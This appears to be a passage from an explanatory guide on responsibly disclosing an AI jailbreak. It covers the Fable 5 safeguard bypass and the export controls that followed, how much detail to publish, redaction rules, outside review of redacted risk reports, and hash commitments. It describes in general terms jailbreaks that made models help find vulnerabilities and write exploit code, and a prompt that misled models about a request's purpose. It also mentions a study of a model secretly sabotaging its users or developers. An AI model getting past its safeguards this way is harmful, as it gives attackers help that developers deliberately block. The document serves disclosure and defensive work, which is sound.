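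The government might also want to use a finding itself. US agencies have a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. It is unclear how this process would treat a jailbreak. The researcher can reduce the risk by telling the developers first, since an agency gains little from keeping quiet about a flaw that the developers are already fixing.

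AISI is part of a government department, so it has to answer requests under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. But it can withhold information that someone gave it in confidence, or whose release would harm national security or commercial interests. As with CUI, an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marking is not an exemption. The Act doesn't cover the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

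### How a jailbreak report shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive work. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government several times that the Fable 5 release was coming, and the government did not object.

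Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

On the night of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) mentions a call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House.

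Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that in a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that put both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

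The directive barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that this included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

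Ten days earlier, the June order had said that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing. Export controls rest on separate powers, so the directive didn't contradict the order. But one person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", and an official told Axios that models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

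The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

### How dangerous the Fable 5 bypass was

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which it considers less capable, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers normally block as a safety margin.

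This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If every model can solve an easy problem, the test can't show which would do best on a hard one. Someone would have to try the technique on harder targets to find out whether it could unlock the skills that made Mythos special. Anthropic says it did not expose such skills, but the company's published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

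Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. She thought the researchers had asked questions that defenders ask every day, and that a model that refused to answer them would be less useful for security. Moussouris has held two advisory roles in government and worked on security at Microsoft, so she is well qualified to judge, although Anthropic chose her. She was one of about 100 security professionals who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter made a similar point about other models.

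According to Kahn, she also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles other approaches to the same task.

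Officials' main complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and was "overly confident". The source said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Politics may have contributed too. Kahn cites an unnamed source saying that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her had not helped.

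CAISI's view is public only through Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that the bypass got past, but a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a serious vulnerability. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, so a statement from CAISI itself would carry much more weight.

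### What remains disputed

| Question | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When did Amazon tell Anthropic? | Kahn wrote on 15 June that this was unclear. Anthropic's timeline of 30 June gives no date | A date from either company |
| Who approached whom? | Axios' sources say Amazon called officials. Amazon says that governments often seek its advice and that it doesn't discuss the details | Confirmation from the government or Amazon |
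| What did officials tell Anthropic on 12 June? | An Anthropic source says the 1 p.m. call gave no details of the threat. An official describes hours of talks before that | A record of the earlier talks |
| Did the safeguards fail? | Anthropic first told officials that the report showed no flaw in its safety systems. It later called the technique a minor bypass and trained a classifier to block it | An independent test on harder targets |
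| Why did the government lift the controls? | Anthropic describes a better classifier and closer cooperation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the Commerce Department acted after the company agreed to security commitments | The government's own reasons |

Any judgment of the two companies depends most on whether and when Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. If Amazon told Anthropic days before calling the White House and Anthropic did nothing, the officials' complaint is much stronger. If Anthropic learned of it only from the government, it had almost no chance to respond. Both companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing vulnerabilities, which gave them a private channel, but it is not known whether Amazon used it.

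The complaint that Anthropic dismissed the problem as isolated is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it received no details, since a company needs to know something about a problem to call it isolated. Both could be true if Anthropic already knew about Amazon's report but officials did not say on the 1 p.m. call that the report described the threat they meant.

### The missing steps

Anthropic said on 12 June that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. A written report with the prompt, results and versions tested would have let its engineers start reproducing the flaw at once. It would also have made it harder to dispute later what the company knew.

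No public account describes a government body checking Amazon's finding before the directive went out. CAISI could probably have compared Fable 5 with other models in a few days, since the comparison needed only Amazon's examples and models that already existed. No common scale existed for rating the result, and Anthropic published its draft severity scale only after the controls ended.

The government may have felt it couldn't wait a few days. It had heard from at least six companies about what it considered the most capable hacking model available to the public. An emergency deadline would be reasonable if attackers were already using the bypass, but no one has said publicly that they were. Even in an emergency, officials could have told Anthropic their concerns and asked it to block more cybersecurity requests while everyone investigated. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the weaker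 Opus 4.8, so such a temporary limit seems feasible. The export controls instead cut off every user, including people using the models to defend their systems.

Anthropic could also have handled it better, if the officials' account is right. A developer that thinks a report is minor should show its evidence and offer a temporary restriction while others check it. This would have annoyed some customers for a few days, but that is much less than Anthropic lost.

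Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing, and monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These promises should help when Anthropic hears of a jailbreak first, but not much when a third party goes straight to the government, because nothing in them commits officials to tell the company what they have received.

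### Whom the researcher should tell, and when

Her jailbreak is broader than Amazon's bypass appears to have been, and it works on three companies' models, so a government could easily overreact to it. She can make that less likely by telling the developers first and giving officials enough context to judge the danger.

| When | Whom she tells | What she sends |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A, B and C | Her reports or requests for a contact, as planned, with a note that CAISI will get a summary on day 15 |
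| Day 15 | CAISI | Two pages without the prompt: success rates, severity scores, the tools she compared the models with, and how each developer has responded |
| After CAISI has agreed on terms | CAISI | The prompt, in an encrypted annex, if CAISI wants to repeat the tests |
| Day 30 | CAISI | The results of A's and B's first retests |
| A week before she publishes | CAISI and the developers | What she plans to say and which models still have the flaw |

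Fifteen days gives the developers time to reproduce the jailbreak, so CAISI hears about the problem and the response together. On the day she writes to CAISI, she should also send each developer the part of the summary that concerns its model, so nobody can say later that the company didn't know what the government had. If she has signed a developer's NDA, she needs that developer's permission before she writes to CAISI, which is another reason to ask for an exception at the start.

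If she sees signs that attackers are using the jailbreak, she should tell the developers, CISA and CAISI the same day. CISA can warn likely victims, which CAISI isn't set up to do. If she finds a new software flaw during her tests, she should report it separately to the company that makes the software, and can also send it to Gold Eagle.

Before she sends the prompt, she should ask CAISI five questions and try to get the answers in writing:

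1. Will it follow her TLP label?
2. Which other agencies will see the prompt?
3. Which FOIA exemption would it rely on if someone asked for her report?
4. Will it warn her before it releases anything?
5. Will it contact the developer before it recommends action against a model?

CAISI may not be able to promise all of this, especially the last point, which another agency might decide. If the answers are vague, she can offer to demonstrate the jailbreak on a call without handing over the prompt. CAISI would learn that the jailbreak is real but couldn't repeat the tests on its own.

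Her summary should also mention that she ran the model's code only on her own machines. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and a transcript full of working attack code could otherwise suggest that she had done so.

She can send AISI the same summary on the same day if she wants a second opinion or if British organisations rely on the models. She should send it herself because a US agency might mark its own analysis NOFORN and be unable to share it with Britain. If neither body replies, the developers' deadlines stay the same.

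## Deciding what to publish

Once her embargo ends, the researcher can tell the public about the jailbreak, unless she has signed an NDA that forbids it. She can also choose how much to disclose, from a one-line warning to a working attack, and most of the useful options lie between the two.

### The ladder of detail

Each step in this ladder includes the ones above it. The affected developers already have her private report, so "defenders" here means everyone else who protects systems: other developers, companies that build products on the models, and security researchers.

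| What she publishes | What defenders gain | What policymakers gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. That a flaw exists | A reason to question their supplier | Evidence that safeguards can fail | Almost nothing |
| 2. Its class, such as "unlocks many kinds of cyberattack request" | They know which filters to test | They know which industries to warn | A hint that searching is worthwhile |
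| 3. Its success rate | A figure to compare with their own tests | A way to judge how serious it is and whether a fix worked | An idea of how many tries they need |
| 4. The affected models | Customers can add filters or switch models | They know which companies to question | A target |
| 5. The method | They can test other models and block variants | Little more | Skilled attackers can rebuild the attack |
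| 6. The exact prompts | They can repeat the result exactly | Nothing | Anyone can run the attack |
| 7. The harmful outputs | They can check that the answers were dangerous | Nothing that a specialist couldn't tell them | The help itself, without needing a model |

Policymakers have nearly everything they need by the fourth step, but other security researchers need to know the method before they can check her result or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

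The order of these steps isn't always right. If one model is unusually easy to break, naming it may help attackers more than a vague description of the method would. This is the attention hazard that the Frontier Model Forum's biology tiers try to limit. Steps can also be more dangerous together. For example, a separate success rate for each named model gives attackers a ranking of targets, so the researcher might publish only a range until the developers have fixed the flaw.

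A fix makes the prompt less dangerous, at least on the repaired model, but the harmful outputs remain as dangerous as before. Attack code, for example, still runs after A has repaired the chatbot that wrote it. Her plan to reconsider publishing the prompt later therefore makes sense, but she should never publish the outputs.

### The argument over openness

Security researchers usually publish a software flaw eventually, and AI researchers have borrowed their reasons for doing so. An early dispute over publishing AI work began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text. OpenAI worried about fake news and fake reviews, so it released smaller versions first and held back the largest.

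Critics thought withholding GPT-2 was futile or harmful. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code so that others could study the threat. Drawing on computer security, the team argued that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders need to know an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is a poor form of protection. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 to show how easy it was to replicate.

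*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether those reasons still hold outside computer security. It compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone.

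Software flaws do well by this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers could probably also have found the flaw on their own. Locks do badly, as happened in 2003 when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

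Some AI misuse is even harder to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

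Supporters of openness can reasonably reply that a jailbreak exploits a product its owner can change, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly concerned with technology that exploits people's habits. A can repair its hosted model centrally, like a website, but C's downloaded copies are harder to repair, like the locks. The same test can therefore support publishing the prompt if only A's model has the flaw, and withholding it if C's does too.

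The framework also deliberately excludes the benefits of openness that are unrelated to security. Shevlane and Dafoe mention one such benefit, that outsiders can hold laboratories to account. For a jailbreak, the first four steps provide most of that benefit and give attackers little help.

Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the possibility that somebody else will publish a flaw anyway, and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten researchers know a prompt and each publishes it because the other nine might, the prompt becomes public only because they all expected it to. This argument for secrecy works for a small group of professionals who share some norms. It is less convincing when thousands of hobbyists trade jailbreaks online, since they won't follow the field's norms whatever the researcher does.

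The GPT-2 case left unclear whether delaying release was worthwhile. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay was unnecessary, or that it guarded, with little downside, against a risk that turned out to be small.

### An easy flaw and a hard one

Publication helps some attackers more than others. An expert may find the flaw alone, and a beginner may not be able to use it even with instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the people in between, who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. The size of this group depends on what the researcher publishes.

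Suppose 1,000 people want help with cyberattacks. The invented figures below show how the difficulty of finding a flaw changes the downside of each step.

| | Would find it alone | Could use a description of the method | Could use the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily rediscovered flaw | 400 | 450 | 950 |
| Hard flaw | 1 | 200 | 950 |

Describing the method adds 50 attackers for the easy flaw and 199 for the hard one, while publishing the prompt adds 550 for the easy flaw and 949 for the hard one. "Attackers already know this" is therefore a decent reason to describe an easy flaw but a weak reason to post the prompt, because only the more capable attackers already know it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, such as states.

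Publishing a flaw that is easy to find may not tell the developer anything new either. The developer does need to hear about a flaw that is hard to find, but a private report informs the developer without telling anyone else. Coordinated disclosure therefore removes much of the defensive case for publishing a method. Publication still has some benefits, because other developers can test for the flaw, researchers can learn from it, and a slow company may feel pressure to act.

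But publishing a flaw in full can be right even when the flaw is very hard to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an improved attack, found with its Mythos Preview model, on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a computer verify who sent a message. Very few attackers could have found the flaw alone, but HAWK was a candidate in a US government search for new standards, so few products, if any, depended on it. Cryptographers could strengthen or reject it before anyone built it into browsers and banking systems.

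The researcher doesn't yet know how hard her jailbreak is to find. She could give two experienced testers only the second-step description and a week to look for it, if they agree to keep the results private. If both find it, she can describe the method fairly freely after the embargo. If neither does, she should be more careful, although two failures don't prove that a determined criminal would fail too.

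### What the law lets developers withhold

No general law requires the researcher to publish anything. Some rules now require large developers to publish safety documents or show them to regulators, but all of these rules exempt some information from public disclosure.

| Rules | Status in November 2026 | What the public version may leave out | Who gets the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws | The developer must keep it for five years |
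| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In the text passed in 2025, much the same, plus details that would invade employees' or customers' privacy | In the 2025 text, state officials could ask for a copy with only the cuts that federal law requires |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers a year later | The Act doesn't make developers publish their safety tests | Regulators can demand documents but must keep them confidential |
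| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office, with cuts only where national security law requires them |

California's SB 53 is the main law in force that requires public documents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it took effect at the start of 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

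The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that cuts something from these documents to describe the character of the cut and justify it, but only as far as the reason for the cut permits. This limit is sensible, since a full explanation could reveal the secret, but it also lets a developer be very vague.

The redaction clause doesn't appoint anyone to check the redactions. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of the law. If a jailbreak got a model to give expert help with biological weapons, a developer couldn't legally cut it from a risk summary and then claim that nobody had ever broken the relevant safeguards. But an official would need some reason to suspect the claim before asking for the full text.

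The researcher's jailbreak may fall outside SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and her jailbreak mainly helps human hackers. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about the jailbreak.

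As Martinez (2025) points out, the right to make cuts also has a gap because it applies only to published documents, although developers often hold other companies' confidential information under NDAs. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. State law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the public shouldn't see them, but a developer could still worry that including a partner's information would breach a contract.

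New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so developers should check the final wording before relying on the 2025 text. One clear advantage of the 2025 version was that officials could see almost everything hidden from the public.

The EU gives officials more detail than it gives the public. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and information that affects public or national security. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know much more than Californian officials about a model's weaknesses, while the public in both places reads similar summaries.

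### What Anthropic cut in 2026

Most of the public examples come from Anthropic, largely because it publishes long risk reports and has let outsiders review them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits Anthropic to publishing these reports with some redactions, which may include details such as training methods and partner organisations.

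Readers sometimes can't tell what kind of information has been cut. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". The appendix could describe a jailbreak, a security system or a customer.

A more useful note would give the subject, the reason and the effect on the conclusion. Developer A could write, for example:

> [One paragraph removed. It describes how our staff investigate blocked requests. Reason: cybersecurity. It does not change our estimate of the risk.]

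An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, but a reader would know what was missing and have a claim to check.

Anthropic also cut an entire incident from its August 2026 Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The 24-minute review found that Anthropic could have described the incident in abstract terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

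Missing information is harder to notice when the author doesn't indicate that something was left out. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. It gave only about 50 organisations access to the model, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, complained that the 244-page system card, which describes the model and its tests, gave no count of these vulnerabilities, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate.

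Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. Anthropic reasonably withheld the details of unpatched flaws, but it could still have published the totals and the error rate. Those figures would have helped readers judge the claim and been of very little use to attackers.

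The results that Anthropic has since reported from outside firms support its claim better than the critics might have expected, but readers couldn't have known this in April.

Government bodies also leave findings out of what they publish. The AI Security Institute's short account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI contains no technical findings. It refers readers to the companies' own posts, so the companies decided how much to disclose. The public got less from the NIST-linked exercise in Arlington, whose report was never published.

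### A reviewer who reads the full text

Outsiders who can't see a redacted passage can rely on a reviewer who has seen it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed redacted material for Anthropic several times. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot risk report after seeing drafts with and without the redactions (METR, 2025).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) provides the clearest account of how such a check works. The risk report considered whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine its users or developers in ways that could later lead to catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages that it had cut from the public version. METR assessed the cuts in four ways:

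- It considered what kind of information they contained and how much Anthropic had cut.
- It decided whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.
- It weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency.
- It checked whether the missing text mattered to any of its disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had attributed four cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted these labels overall, but thought that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive without containing intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

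This is good evidence that the cuts didn't hide a different conclusion, but not that all of them would satisfy California's SB 53. The law protects trade secrets, and a passage can embarrass a company or help its competitors without being a trade secret.

METR's review also shows why checking the marked cuts isn't enough. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers contained facts that weren't in either version of the report. For example, an automated scan for harmful incentives in the model's training had failed on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic also told METR that an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had problems. As a result, the published result probably overstated the model's ability.

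Readers know about both problems only because METR mentioned them. METR certified five cuts but not the completeness of the report, since it didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included each of the things it had said privately. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) similarly argues that trusting the August report depends on Anthropic not having silently left out something worse.

A review can also lead to more disclosure. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automating AI research but found the published evidence inadequate. It then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. Prompting more disclosure seems more valuable than approving redactions, because it gives readers evidence they can judge for themselves.

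The reviewer may need the company's permission to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to METR's announcement. METR added a statement that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Any reviewer could offer such a statement, since it reveals no secrets, and doing so puts the reviewer's reputation at stake.

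The same question came up in an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought company review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. That seems fair, but a regulator that wanted formal oversight couldn't accept the same arrangement.

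Reviews also take time and create a risk of leaks. METR's list of publications dates its two reviews of the August report to 20 October and 5 November, so early readers didn't have them. METR also lists an account of two security incidents it had in 2026. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but each reviewer who has a report's full text adds another way for it to leak.

Mythos 5 could search Anthropic's internal messages for omissions, which METR didn't set out to do in its Opus 4.6 review. But Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and the model's review of Anthropic's report opened with a disclosure of that conflict of interest. A company could use such a search to find problems and then give the results to an outside human reviewer.

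### A hash published in advance

The researcher has already posted a hash of her report to A, as Anthropic does for software flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard reveals each finding in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the date of the commitment |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
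| When the disclosure period ends | Also the project, the type of flaw and an identifier |

If the details Anthropic eventually publishes match the hash, it hasn't changed them in the meantime. This would stop a company from rewriting a vague guess after someone else found the real flaw.

A matching hash doesn't prove the "date committed". Anthropic takes that date from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day the company calculated or listed the hash. An outsider who wants firm evidence of the date needs a copy of the page saved that day by a third party, such as a web archive.

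A hash also can't show that a flaw is real or serious, because anyone can calculate one from nonsense. A dishonest company could publish thousands of hashes of guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger and marking them, so readers can count the withdrawals but can't see what was in them. The ledger doesn't show flaws that Anthropic found but never listed.

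The random string in the researcher's file prevents others from discovering what the file says by hashing guesses until one matches her hash. Her report is long enough that guessing would be unlikely to work even without the string, but a single sentence, such as "Developer B's model has the flaw", would be easy to guess.

Developers could use the same technique for redactions. SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't require a hash. If A published a hash of the original text with each redacted report, an investigator in 2030 could confirm that A had kept that text unaltered. If A hashed each redacted passage separately, with its own random string, it could reveal one passage without revealing the others. A reviewer would still have to judge whether the redactions were justified.

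### The researcher's public summary

Suppose A has passed both retests, but B still has no fix when the embargo ends on day 59. C has warned the companies that host its model, and they have had 30 days to respond. The researcher writes a short notice for general readers and a longer account for security teams and policymakers.

Her short notice before B's fix stays on the first two steps of the ladder:

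> I have found a way to make several widely used AI models help with cyberattack requests that they normally refuse. At least one of the models still has this flaw. I have told the developers, and I am not publishing the method.

Her longer account goes as far as the fourth step:

> I tested one prompt 50 times on each of three models. It got them to help with several unrelated kinds of cyberattack request in 44% to 90% of attempts, depending on the model. Developer A has blocked the prompt, and the block held when I retested it. Developer B had not fixed the flaw 59 days after I first contacted it. Developer C's model is downloadable, so existing copies will keep the flaw. Companies that use B's or C's model should screen requests with their own filters and limit what the model can access. I have left out the prompt, an explanation of why it works, and the models' answers because they would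 help attackers. I know of no attacks using this prompt. I posted a hash of my original report on [date].

She names B because its customers can protect themselves and because the deadline would mean little if B could miss it unnoticed. She gives the success rates as a range so that attackers can't tell which model is easiest to attack. If B's model were the only one with the flaw and she knew the method was easy to guess, she might reasonably leave out the name for a few more weeks.

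B passes its retests a month later. Her short notice can now be more specific:

> Developers A and B have blocked a prompt that made their AI models help with cyberattacks. Their customers do not need to do anything. Developer C has fixed the flaw in its newest model, but older downloaded copies still have it. Anyone who runs an older copy for other people should replace it or add filters.

The longer account after the fix gives separate results and a general idea of the method:

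> The prompt misled the models about the purpose of a request. Before any fix, it worked in 40 of 50 attempts on model A, 22 of 50 on model B and 45 of 50 on model C. After the fixes to A and B, it failed in all 300 attempts on each, and 20 rewordings also failed on both. Older downloaded copies of C are unchanged. The retests suggest that the prompt now works less than 1% of the time on A and B, but they do not show that every other prompt will fail. I have left out the exact prompt and the features that made it effective because they may still work on other models, and I will reconsider this in 12 months. I do not plan to publish the models' answers. [Name], who does not work for any of the developers, has read my full report and agrees that these cuts do not change its conclusions. The hash I posted on [date] matches the copy [name] read.

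The developers and CAISI see each version a week beforehand and can correct mistakes or warn her that a sentence reveals too much. She shouldn't promise to let them approve the text, though. B in particular might find the sentence about the 59 days too sensitive to publish.
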